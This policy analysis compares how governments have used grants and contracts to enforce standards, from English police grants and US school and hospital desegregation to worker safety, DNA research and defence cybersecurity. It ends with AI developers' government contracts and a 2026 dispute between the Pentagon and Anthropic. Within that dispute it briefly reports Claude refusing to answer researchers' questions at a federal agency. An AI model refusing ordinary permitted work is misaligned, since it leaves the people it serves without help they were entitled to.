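Boroughs with fewer than 5,000 people could never receive the grant, which makes them a rough comparison group. Among larger boroughs, the number of inefficient forces fell from 63 to about 20 by 1870. Of the 51 small boroughs the inspectors started with, 31 still had inefficient forces in 1870. In both groups, some towns solved the problem by letting the county police them. The small boroughs' slower progress may be due to their ineligibility for the grant. But the comparison exaggerates the grant's effect, because many small boroughs employed only one or two constables, and the inspectors thought forces that small could hardly be efficient however much was spent on them.

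Some towns that could have had the grant went without it. The police forces of Ashton-under-Lyne, Oldham, Stockport and Macclesfield were still inefficient in 1870. Sunderland's council committee objected so strongly to outside interference that it told the Home Secretary it did not want the grant for 1856–57. He replied that refusing the money would not excuse the town from inspection. The inspector found the force efficient, and the committee took its £996 15s. 6d., though some members remained suspicious of it.

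In 1874 the government raised the grant from a quarter to a half. The £720 improvement now made sense for the town in the example, because the town would pay only £1,360 for the larger force. A grant of a half covers any improvement that less than doubles a town's costs. A Home Office memorandum that April also described the increase as an opportunity to gain more control over the police. Ministers did not always want that control. Sir William Harcourt, Home Secretary from 1880, ridiculed the inspectors' standard for the number of constables and later called the inspectors "absolutely useless".

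The bigger grant did not help boroughs that couldn't claim it. Inspectors had been asking for compulsory mergers since the early 1860s, and in 1888 Parliament abolished the separate forces of boroughs with fewer than 10,000 people. That cut the number of forces by 40, to 183, and removed nearly all the remaining inefficient ones.

### Webb's case for buying control

Sidney Webb, a socialist economist who helped found the London School of Economics, made the classic argument for this method in *Grants in Aid* (1911). He distinguished three ways for a central government to deal with local ones. In France and Germany, officials under close central supervision did most of the local work. American cities did largely as they liked, which he called the "Anarchy of Local Autonomy" and blamed for the worst local government in any country claiming to be civilised. Britain had stumbled on a third way,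 in which the national government had since 1832 "bought" the rights to inspect, audit, criticise and control one local service after another by subsidising it.

Webb thought national officials had wider experience than any town council and that the nation had a stake in local schools and drains. But he expected elected councillors, who were spending their own ratepayers' money, to resent direct orders from Whitehall. A grant gave the officials' advice some weight and left councillors free to experiment. He also wanted grants to even out the burden between rich and poor districts, and complained that some did the opposite because the government distributed them by the value of local property. He estimated that grants had grown from under £100,000 in 1830 to nearly £30 million in 1911–12, about 18 per cent of the government's revenue.

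He cited the police Act of 1856 as a law that worked because a grant supported it. Schools are a better example, because the government secured their inspection by offering them grants. Sunderland could not have avoided inspection by turning down the money, because Parliament had ordered the inspection of police forces. The grant paid forces to do what the inspectors advised.

The economist Edwin Cannan disliked these "efficiency grants". In *The history of local rates in England*, he argued that they hand the citizen over to official experts, who nearly always want the public to spend more on their own department. He compared a ratepayer who hoped to save money this way to a donkey following a wisp of hay. Cannan, who had spent ten years on a town council, thought inspectors did better work when they had to rely on argument.

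Cannan suggests in *The history of local rates in England* that the Home Office interfered so little with the police partly because it had to withhold the whole grant or none of it. Education officials could withhold money piece by piece, so they had a threat they could use every day, and they used it to enforce a bad test. A credible penalty makes a standard more effective whether the standard is good or poor.

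### Southern schools

In 1954 the US Supreme Court ruled that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. In 1963–64, still only about 1 per cent of black pupils in the eleven states of the old Confederacy went to school with any white pupils, according to figures in Gerald Rosenberg's *The Hollow Hope* (1991).

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 then banned racial discrimination in any programme that received federal money, and the Elementary and Secondary Education Act of 1965 created a large new grant for districts with poor children. Many southern districts were very poor, so they could now get a lot of money, but only if they convinced federal officials that they were desegregating.

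In 1966 the officials issued numerical guidelines for districts that let pupils choose their school. If 4 or 5 per cent of black pupils had moved to white schools the year before, for example, officials would normally expect the share to triple. They could check this by counting, but the standard was still low.

*Paying for Progress* (Cascio, Gordon, Lewis and Reber, 2010) measured the effect of the grants. The formula multiplied the number of poor children in a district by half the state's average spending per pupil, so equally poor districts in different states stood to lose different amounts. Districts with more at risk in 1966 were more likely to desegregate, but they did only just enough to keep their money. Unlike later court orders, the grants did not bring black and white pupils together in large numbers. Districts with more money at stake were also less likely to be under a court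 order by 1970, which suggests that the grants made some court orders unnecessary.

Rosenberg's figures show a similar pattern. The share of black pupils who attended school with any white pupils was about 17 per cent in 1966–67 and 32 per cent in 1968–69. By then the Supreme Court had demanded plans that worked, and the share rose to about 86 per cent in 1970–71. The funding rules contributed to this rise indirectly, because a federal appeals court had adopted much of the 1966 guidelines as a standard for its own orders.

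Officials did act on the threat to cut off money, but political pressure could stop them. They held up about $30 million for Chicago's schools in October 1965, then released it within days after the mayor complained to President Johnson. They were tougher on the South, where they had begun proceedings against about 600 school districts by March 1970. Then a new administration brought almost no new cases until a court ordered it to resume in 1973.

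### Hospitals in four months

Federal money helped build segregated hospitals. The Hill-Burton Act of 1946 expressly allowed grants for separate facilities, and an appeals court did not strike down that provision until 1963. So a grant does not bring reform unless the government attaches the right condition to it.

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, was due to start paying hospitals on 1 July 1966. The Civil Rights Act already applied, and the administration decided that segregated hospitals would get no payments. A small office in the Public Health Service had a few months to check thousands of hospitals. It borrowed several hundred people from elsewhere in the health bureaucracy, trained them briefly and sent them to check whether black and white patients shared rooms and whether black doctors could admit patients. Hospital workers and local civil rights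 groups told them where managers had faked integration for the visit.

David Barton Smith's history *The Power to Heal* (2016) estimates that about a thousand hospitals integrated in less than four months. Most American hospitals had clearance when the payments began.

This threat was stronger than the one to the schools, partly because older people fill a large share of hospital beds, so few hospitals could afford to refuse Medicare. The government was also deciding whether to start paying, and refusing to start is easier than cutting off a hospital that patients already rely on. Even so, officials worried that on 1 July pensioners in some southern towns would find they couldn't use their insurance at the only hospital.

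It is less clear how much patients gained. Anderson, Charles and Rees (2020) used the dates when hospitals in five Deep South states were certified to look for an effect on infant deaths. They found that access to a newly certified hospital did not narrow the gap in death rates between black and white babies, which fits accounts of the changes as largely cosmetic. Inspectors on a short visit could see whether patients' rooms were integrated, but could not easily tell whether black mothers would get the same care when no inspector was there.

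The government decided that Medicare's payments for the services of doctors in private practice did not count as federal financial assistance, so accepting them did not make the doctors subject to the ban on discrimination.

### Letting a private body do the checking

Congress handled the quality of care differently. Under the 1965 law that created Medicare, hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission, a private body founded by medical and hospital associations, counted as meeting most of the programme's health and safety conditions. This meant the government did not have to inspect thousands of hospitals itself. But the hospitals paid the Commission for its surveys, so the system had some of the same weaknesses as Gujarat's old audit system.

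In 1972 Congress let state agencies inspect a sample of accredited hospitals as a check on their accreditation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined 500 of these inspections from 2000 to 2002. State inspectors had found serious deficiencies in 157 of the hospitals. The Joint Commission had missed them in 123 of those, or 78 per cent.

Some of the gap may exist because the two teams visited at different times, and a hospital can change in a few weeks. The Commission was also redesigning its surveys when the GAO reported in 2004. But the GAO found that Medicare officials could not withdraw the Commission's status, although they could withdraw that of other accrediting bodies, because it came directly from the statute. For decades, the government could discover that the Commission was missing problems and do very little about it.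 Congress removed this special status in 2008.

### Scoring the cases

The table rates each case on the conditions for effective funding leverage. The ratings are judgements, and the last column gives the result.

| Case | Need for the money | Ease of complying | Detection | Credible threat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting school inspectors, from 1839 | High | High | High | High | Inspectors in every aided school |
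| Payment by results, 1862–97 | High | High for passing tests, lower for teaching well | High for test results, low for understanding | High | More drill and a narrower syllabus |
| Police in boroughs eligible for the grant | Medium | Medium | High for numbers | Medium | Most inefficient forces improved |
| Police in boroughs under 5,000 | None, as they were excluded | Low | High | None | Slower improvement, then abolition |
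| Southern schools, 1966 | High in poor districts | Low, because white voters objected | High for head counts | Medium | Just enough desegregation to qualify |
| Hospital desegregation, 1966 | High | Medium | Medium | High | Fast change, at least on the surface |
| Hospital quality, through accreditation | High | Medium | Low | Low | Many serious problems missed |

A high score predicts that recipients will meet the condition as the funder measures it. Payment by results scores as high as any entry in the table, but Arnold thought it was ruining the schools.

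The ratings also don't account for when the relevant laws were passed. Only the English school grants clearly came before a statute they might have encouraged. Parliament created the police grant and the duty to have a police force in the same Act, and Congress had banned discrimination in federally funded programmes before it created Medicare or the new school grants. The American cases are good evidence that money can help enforce a law that people have been ignoring, but they can't show that money would have led Congress to pass the law.

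## Contract and research-grant conditions that served as safety rules

In 1936, the Walsh-Healey Public Contracts Act required government suppliers to keep their workplaces safe. Congress did not give federal officials the right to inspect most American workplaces until 34 years later. Because the funding condition came first, the act is a better test than Medicare or the southern school grants of whether such a condition leads to a statute.

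### Safety terms for government suppliers

Congress was mainly concerned with wages. It was unclear in 1936 whether the Constitution allowed a general minimum wage, so Congress set one for government suppliers as a stopgap, according to *Liberalism at Work*, a history of American workplace safety policy. The safety condition stopped suppliers from recovering the cost of higher wages by spending less on protection. It applied to firms with federal contracts worth more than $10,000. The Department of Labor could inspect their workplaces and bar violators from federal contracts for three years.

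For the first 24 years, the federal safety condition added little to state law. Under the contract clause, as the Department of Labor reproduces it, compliance with state safety laws counted as evidence of meeting the condition. The department published its advice in an informal "Green Book" and encouraged the states to do the inspecting, but few did much of it. *A Short History of Private and Public Activities* reports that in a 1968 survey, most states had more game wardens than safety inspectors.

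In December 1960 the department made most of the Green Book mandatory without holding hearings or warning anyone. According to Judson MacLaury's *The Job Safety Law of 1970*, business opposition grew for three years and peaked at two weeks of hearings in March 1964, where more than 100 witnesses, mostly from industry, produced 1,347 pages of testimony. They argued that the rules were illegal and technically poor, and that they undermined both the states' programmes and industry's own voluntary efforts. MacLaury was the department's historian, so he had good access to its files and perhaps some sympathy for its side.

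Despite the impression that testimony might give, the department enforced the rules lightly. It had 23 people and a budget of less than $400,000 to enforce both these rules and a similar law on service contracts. In 1969 it inspected 3,750 worksites, about 5 per cent of the 75,000 firms covered. It found violations at 95 per cent of them and recorded 33,000 in total, or nearly nine per site inspected. It issued 34 formal complaints and barred two firms, compared with three barred the year before.

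In the rule for funding conditions, p was almost zero. If a three-year ban would have cost a supplier $10 million, a 2 in 75,000 chance of being barred meant an expected loss of about $270 a year, barely enough to buy a machine guard. Some suppliers presumably fixed what the inspectors pointed out, since the department preferred advice and training to penalties. But a firm that ignored the condition was unlikely to be inspected, and had almost nothing to fear if it was.

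### The uranium mines

The Department of Labor's power over contractors proved more useful in a dispute within the government. In May 1966 President Johnson called for action on the effects of work on health. The Department of Labor and the Department of Health, Education and Welfare both began drafting a national programme, but by the end of the year they were deadlocked over which of them would run it.

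In 1967 the public learned that almost a hundred uranium miners had died of lung cancer since the 1940s, and that up to a thousand more might. The Atomic Energy Commission had known since 1947 that radiation in the mines was dangerously high. Several agencies had some authority over the mines, but none had clear responsibility. On 4 May a council of federal agencies failed to choose between the commission's recommended limit and the Department of Labor's stricter one. The next day Labor Secretary Willard Wirtz imposed the stricter limit under the Walsh-Healey Act, again without a hearing.

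MacLaury thinks this move was decisive in shaping the national programme, because the White House budget office then chose the Department of Labor's proposal over its rival's. *Tragedy in the Uranium Mines* (MacLaury 1998), his paper on the episode, credits the push for legislation itself to the outlook of the Johnson administration. The contract power therefore helped to settle which department would get the new inspectorate, but the episode is much weaker evidence that there would have been no inspectorate without that power.

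### From contract terms to general law

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 covered some 55 million workers and created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which needed rules it could enforce immediately. Section 6(a), reproduced in OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards*, required the labor secretary to adopt existing federal standards and the voluntary "consensus" standards of private bodies, unless a standard would not improve safety. For two years he could do this without the usual rule-making procedure.

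Within about three years, limits on chemicals in workplace air went from voluntary advice to a condition of federal contracts, and then to a legal requirement for nearly all companies. By 1968 an association of government hygienists had recommended limits for nearly 400 substances, but companies generally did not adopt them. In 1969 the Department of Labor made the limits a condition of federal contracts under the Walsh-Healey Act. After 1971 OSHA adopted the same limits for industry in general.

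Tillipman describes the same sequence in modern procurement, from policy to contract condition to formal law. The Walsh-Healey rules gave the new inspectorate a starting point for its first standards, which is part of what a funding condition would do under the first hypothesis.

OSHA says that most of its exposure limits have not changed since that first adoption and are outdated and inadequate. The hygienists kept revising their own list, but OSHA had to take every later change through the full procedure, which had produced limits for only 26 substances by the late 1980s. A legislature that hurriedly copies today's AI safety frameworks into law could have the same problem.

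### What else drove the Act

A rarely enforced contract rule is an unlikely reason for Congress to pass a major law. In *The Origins of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970*, Donnelly (1982) tested four more popular explanations for the Act and rejected them all.

Rising danger at work does not explain the law. Injuries rose from 1.95 million in 1960 to 2.2 million in 1967, but the workforce grew faster, so the injury rate fell slightly. No such law was passed in the 1920s, when about 20,000 workers a year died. Press attention does not explain the law either. The New York Times ran seven articles on workplace safety in 1967, when officials drafted the bill, and 53 in 1968, after Johnson had sent it to Congress. Donnelly found little cooperation between environmentalists and workers before 1970. Union leaders did not push hard either. The main union federation's 24-page programme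 for the 1964 election gave workplace safety eleven sentences, on page 22.

Donnelly credits ordinary union members, who often defied their own leaders. In June 1965, 12,000 truck drivers in the Philadelphia area walked out after a company fired four men for refusing work they thought dangerous. They ignored a court order, and within a week the city's big food chains were a day from closing. Similar strikes hit mines and car plants. By 1967 polls showed Johnson losing to any leading Republican, and his party feared these workers would desert it. Richard Nixon wanted the same votes after 1968, so he could not simply drop the issue.

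This account of why both parties wanted a law is persuasive, but it does not fully fit the timing. The departments had started drafting in 1966, before the polls turned, so the election probably explains why the bill suddenly became a priority better than why it existed. Wirtz himself learned only days beforehand that Johnson had made it a main part of his programme.

None of Donnelly's explanations involves government contracts, but the Walsh-Healey experience did provide an argument for a statute. Johnson justified his bill partly by pointing to inadequate standards, poor enforcement and a patchwork of ineffective federal laws. The failure of the contract condition may therefore have helped the case for a statute more than its success would have.

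Suppliers did not campaign for a general law that would bind their competitors, although the first hypothesis predicts that they would. Perhaps the contract rules cost them so little in practice that they had nothing to gain from extending the rules to competitors. The US Chamber of Commerce led the opposition to Johnson's bill, which died in 1968. The Chamber then supported Nixon's weaker version because that bill put an independent board in charge instead of the Department of Labor, and because business had come to think some law was inevitable.

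In the Senate, Nixon's version came within two votes of replacing the Democrats' bill. The final Act let the labor secretary set standards and had a separate commission hear appeals. Congress removed a provision that would have let officials close a plant in cases of imminent danger, so they had to ask a court first, as they would under Anthropic's draft bill.

An article in Resources, published by an American research institute, estimated that OSHA could inspect only about 2 per cent of firms a year, a smaller share than under Walsh-Healey. But because the Act covered 4.1 million workplaces, 2 per cent meant about 82,000 visits a year, more than twenty times as many as in 1969, and randomised studies have since found that such visits reduce injuries. The government was slow to use its buying power to support the new law. GAO found 261 federal contractors with worksites where OSHA had proposed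 safety penalties of $15,000 or more in fiscal year 1994.

### A condition on research grants

Recombinant DNA research joins genetic material from different organisms, often inside bacteria that then copy it. In the early 1970s, some of the scientists who invented these methods worried that they might accidentally create a new disease. They paused, and at a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California they agreed on precautions. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Donald Fredrickson judged that those agreements were losing their influence by the following year. As director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, he made the voluntary standard a condition of NIH funding.

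The guidelines NIH issued on 23 June 1976 matched precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Physical containment had four grades, and the strictest, P4, required an isolated laboratory with negative air pressure, so that air would leak in rather than out. Environmental Law Reporter (1977) adds that scientists also had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. These bacteria provided a second barrier if physical containment failed.

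At first the guidelines bound only research that NIH paid for. Other federal agencies soon adopted them for their own grants, and most companies chose to comply, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Today an institution that takes any federal money for such research must follow the guidelines for all of it, including privately funded projects, as *Innovation in biosafety oversight* explains. Thornby, the invented research institute, could not avoid them by moving a risky experiment to one of its charity-funded laboratories.

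Each institution has a biosafety committee that reviews and approves experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, it must have at least five members, including at least two from outside the institution who represent the local community. Such a committee knows the laboratory and can handle small changes quickly, but it is not an inspectorate in the sense used here, because most of its members may work for the institution whose experiments they judge.

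The scientists had initially wanted even less local control. They did not want colleagues second-guessing their experiments and preferred to deal with an NIH office in Bethesda. That office then had to approve every change to a project already under way, and delays accumulated. The guidelines clearly needed revision within six months, but they included no procedure for it. Infectious disease specialists, whom the molecular biologists had largely left out, thought the standard laboratory bacterium was unlikely ever to cause an epidemic. The relaxed guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979, about thirty months after NIH issued the first version.

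### Twelve bills and no law

Companies had no grants to lose, so a committee of federal agencies concluded in 1977 that only a statute could extend the guidelines to everyone. Environmental Law Reporter described a near consensus that Congress would pass some kind of law. Members introduced twelve bills in the 1977–78 Congress, but none passed.

Burke Zimmerman, in *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a memo for a House subcommittee, says everyone involved agreed that the safety standards would be the NIH guidelines. He attributes the 1977 bills' difficulties instead to their administrative detail, which attracted many amendments, and to scientists who misread the bills as repression. Universities also wanted federal law to override stricter local rules, while environmental groups lobbied against that. Fredrickson stresses the scientists' appeals to Congress and complains that "medieval features" of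 the first bills kept reappearing in later ones.

Zimmerman was promoting a simpler bill that would have lasted two years. The bill shows what a legislature has to add to a grant condition to make it a law. The guidelines' containment sections could apply to companies as they stood, but the enforcement section could not, because it depended on the grant application process. The bill would therefore have let the health secretary inspect companies, impose a civil penalty of $5,000 and seek a court order. The secretary could have delegated most inspections to the local committees. Fredrickson personally endorsed the plan, but after the revised guidelines came out he wrote that attempts at a statute need not be revived soon.

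*Innovation in biosafety oversight* says the bills failed partly because the guidelines worked. That fits both the rival hypothesis that a funding condition reduces the pressure for a law and what Malhotra and colleagues found about near-universal voluntary programmes. But the danger had also come to seem smaller, which would have weakened support for the bills regardless of what NIH did.

### Success or gap?

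*Pathogen Security* treats the guidelines as a model of self-governance because NIH could update them as scientists learned more, laboratories outside the grant system also used them, and scientists avoided a restrictive law. NIH did use this flexibility from 1978, when it began revising the guidelines every few months. A statute based on the fears of 1976 might have kept harmless experiments in expensive laboratories for years.

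Critics at the time objected that researchers could escape the rules by changing funders. According to The Harvard Crimson, the biologist George Wald argued that some pioneers of the field sat on the boards of companies that funded experiments and wanted to sell the field's products.

The early history of Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, gives this objection some support. Copying the natural human gene for insulin required a P4 laboratory. To avoid that, co-founder Herbert Boyer arranged in 1977 for chemists to build an artificial gene instead, which bypassed the guidelines, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. But the guidelines were strict because natural DNA might carry unknown animal or viral fragments, and an artificial gene avoided that hazard. The rule therefore led Boyer to choose an arguably safer method, as a good rule should.

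The stronger criticism is that nobody could make a company comply with NIH's rules or check that it had. NIH also had limited power to protect trade secrets, which gave companies a reason not to submit their plans. The health secretary asked other regulators to use their existing powers over private work, and some states and towns passed their own rules. No disaster followed, but that may be more because the work carried little biological risk than because the oversight was effective.

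### Cybersecurity for defence suppliers

The Pentagon has gone further than NIH by changing who checks compliance. Its contracts had long required suppliers that hold sensitive information to protect their computer networks to a set standard, but it largely took their word that they did. In 2019 the department's inspector general reported that contractors were not consistently using required protections, including basic ones such as strong passwords.

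The Pentagon uses the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification to check its suppliers' cybersecurity. In the first phase, from November 2025, suppliers mostly assess themselves. The second phase, scheduled for November 2026, will require many suppliers with sensitive information to pass an assessment by an accredited outside firm before they can win a contract.

This raises p, because someone now inspects the network and can catch a false claim. But the supplier chooses and pays the assessor, as polluting plants in Gujarat did. The assessment also costs small suppliers a larger share of their revenue than big ones, so some small firms may give up defence work. And if there are too few assessors, a company with excellent security could lose a contract while it waits to be assessed.

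Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme requires much less. Since 2014 the government has made it a condition of some contracts, and other organisations can join voluntarily. At the basic level a firm answers questions about a few simple protections, such as firewalls and software updates, and an outside body reviews the answers. A higher level adds technical tests. Most British firms have never joined, which suggests that a requirement in some government contracts does little to spread a standard among companies that sell to other customers.

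Supporters point out that certified firms make fewer insurance claims, but careful firms are more likely to seek a certificate, the same problem Levine described with voluntary safety schemes. Neither the American nor the British scheme has led to a law that requires companies in general to adopt its controls, and there is little sign that either has prevented such a law.

### What separated the cases

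| | Walsh-Healey | Recombinant DNA | Defence certification | Cyber Essentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 75,000 federal suppliers | Federally funded institutions, with companies by choice | Defence suppliers | Suppliers on some contracts, with others by choice |
| Checking | 23 officials | Local committees and an NIH office | Self-assessment, then outside firms for many | Outside review, with tests at the higher level |
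| Pressure for a general law | Strong by 1968 | Strong in 1977, then fading | Weak | Weak |
| Market outside government | Large | Small at first, then growing | Varies by supplier | Large |
| Relation to a statute | Supplied its first standards | Probably helped to replace one | Neither | Neither |

Political pressure best explains which condition was replaced by a statute. Walsh-Healey had the weakest enforcement of the four relative to its size, but the strongest law followed it because both parties wanted the votes of millions of workers. The recombinant DNA guidelines had complete rules, a willing agency and a dozen bills, but no statute followed because the people demanding one lost interest or lost the argument.

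A contract or grant condition that works well may make a statute harder to pass, at least until a company with no government money does serious harm. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use contracts as a first step toward legislation. Most companies complied voluntarily with the DNA guidelines, which made the gap in them look unimportant. Under Walsh-Healey, by contrast, inspectors found violations almost everywhere they went, and Johnson could use the general record of poor enforcement to ask for something better.

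Inspection capacity had less effect on whether a law passed, but it greatly affected whether the condition protected anyone before then. It also affects what a legislature can learn. Twenty-three officials were far too few to stop suppliers from breaking the rules, but they were able to show that it was happening.

All four are limited by how much business a company can find outside government. A supplier that sells mainly to the Pentagon has to get its certificate or change its line of business, while a company with plenty of private customers can turn the contract down. In 1978, a biotechnology firm with private investors had no government contract to which conditions could be attached, so Zimmerman's bill needed fines and a right to inspect.

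## What funding leverage governments have over AI developers

Frontier AI developers have government contracts, unlike the privately financed biotechnology firms of 1978, but these contracts have become very small compared with the companies' other business.

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's ran for two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), so it could bring in at most $100 million a year on average, and the Pentagon could spend far less. The table compares $100 million a year with each company's revenue around the time of the awards, assuming all four awards ran for two years.

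| Developer | Yearly revenue | Basis of the figure | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | $0.5 billion | Forecast for 2025, from unnamed sources in the press | 20 per cent |
| Anthropic | $2.3 billion | First half of 2025, doubled | 4.3 per cent |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | Company statement, unaudited | 1 per cent |
| Google's parent, Alphabet | $350 billion | Audited accounts for 2024 | 0.03 per cent |

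A safety condition might have influenced xAI in 2025, and perhaps Anthropic. But Anthropic's revenue then grew from $4.59 billion in the whole of 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, to $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. (Both figures come from the company's share prospectus, where quarterly results are usually unaudited.) At the later rate, the $100 million a year from the two-year award is about 0.15 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue.

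If a contract condition delayed a new model by a month, customers would keep paying for the old models, so the company would lose only the extra sales from the new one. Anthropic's revenue averaged $5.65 billion a month that quarter. If the delay cost it 10 per cent of one month's sales, it would lose $565 million, more than five times the yearly ceiling of the award. Even a loss of 2 per cent would exceed the ceiling. Some of those sales would only be delayed, and both figures are revenue rather than profit, but the gap is too large for these details to close.

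Under the decision rule for funding conditions, a company complies when the expected loss from a breach exceeds the cost of complying. Here the expected loss can't exceed $100 million a year, even if the Pentagon catches every breach and always cancels. A contract ten times as large would be only about 1.5 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. Contracts of this size are enough to secure inexpensive conditions, such as a common format for test records or an examiner's time, but not a long delay.

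Some of Anthropic's commercial partners have more leverage than the government. According to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, no single customer accounted for more than 10 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but 48 per cent came through its cloud providers. If Amazon and Google demanded an outside inspection, Anthropic would have to take the demand seriously. They have little reason to ask, since they earn money from those sales. Google also builds competing models, which might then face the same demand.

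### What public buyers ask for

Existing purchasing rules mostly protect the buyer. The US defence act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to write a security framework for its AI suppliers, building on its existing cybersecurity certification and covering risks such as tampering with training data and theft of models. If Larkfield, the invented developer, sold to the Pentagon, it might have to guard its models better, but nobody would necessarily check whether those models help someone make a pathogen.

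White House guidance from April 2025 told civilian agencies to protect government data in AI contracts, avoid dependence on one supplier, and test systems before using them for decisions with serious effects on people. Guidance issued that December required contracts for language models to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A government can evidently write a new condition for AI suppliers within months when it cares about the subject.

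European buyers ask for somewhat more on paper. The EU has published optional model clauses for public bodies that buy AI, with sections on risk management, record-keeping and audits. The clauses concern the product being bought. Britain signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025, but these were statements of intent with no penalties. Neither Britain nor the EU appears to have published a contract that makes payment depend on outside tests for catastrophic risk.

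### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The most forceful use of contract leverage on an AI developer so far was an attempt to remove restrictions on how its model could be used. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. The terms for military work allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model or enforce the limits by technical means.

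In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued by email that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very serious. He also thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He said Anthropic was not second-guessing the military's expertise, and he repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers.

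The Pentagon held that a supplier should not have a veto over military decisions. The radio station WFMD reported that its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. Officials also worried that a model might refuse a request during an operation and cost lives. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, said in November that Anthropic's terms also barred battlefield management and weapons development, though the court record lists only two restrictions.

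The Pentagon and Anthropic both have defensible positions. Anthropic is unelected, and a general can't plan around a supplier that may object during a war. But a company may decline to sell a product for a job it thinks the product will do badly. The dispute would have been an ordinary failed negotiation if the Pentagon had simply bought from someone else.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Declaring it a supply chain risk would treat the company as a danger to national security, while using the Act would treat it as essential to national security. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal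 agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to the military.

### Two courts and two statutes

The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to file two lawsuits. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose whichever supplier it liked.

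The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while this one covers risks from "any person". The majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists the evidence that persuaded the majority: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential operation would violate its terms. The dissenting judge thought this law required hostile intent too.

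The first item looks weak. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The second item is stronger because it is what a commander would fear.

The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin saw retaliation for speech, while the appeals court thought Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had prompted the exclusion. In practice, Lin's injunction blocks the broader ban, but the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own contracts and its suppliers' work on them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government only had to win once. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To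 Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it.

### What the threat achieved

The threat put far more than $200 million at risk, because it reached Anthropic's private customers. The company gave the appeals court evidence of potential cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It also warned investors of possible "material revenue losses", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). In its prospectus, it further warned that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases or demand extra contract protections, according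 to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). A company has reason to stress its losses in court and to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so these figures may be high.

Anthropic still refused, and it could afford to. Its quarterly revenue rose from about $4.7 billion at the start of 2026 to $17 billion in the third quarter. On 19 November it listed its shares and raised $81.3 billion, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. Shareholders who care only about the lost business will find it hard to overrule management, because the co-founders together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and a separate trust can choose a majority of the directors.

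The Pentagon was also vulnerable, because it already relied on Claude. It required Anthropic to keep supplying the model for up to six months while forbidding contractors to use it, and used it in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. According to the Pentagon's own account in Fortune (2026), it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers by mid-June, and it promised never to depend on one provider again. Any safety-minded ministry would also need alternative suppliers before it could credibly threaten to cancel a contract.

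The pressure partly worked, since Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions before the talks failed and kept only the two it considered essential to the company's purpose. This fits the decision rule reasonably well if the losses from complying include giving up something a company believes in, though nobody can reliably quantify that loss.

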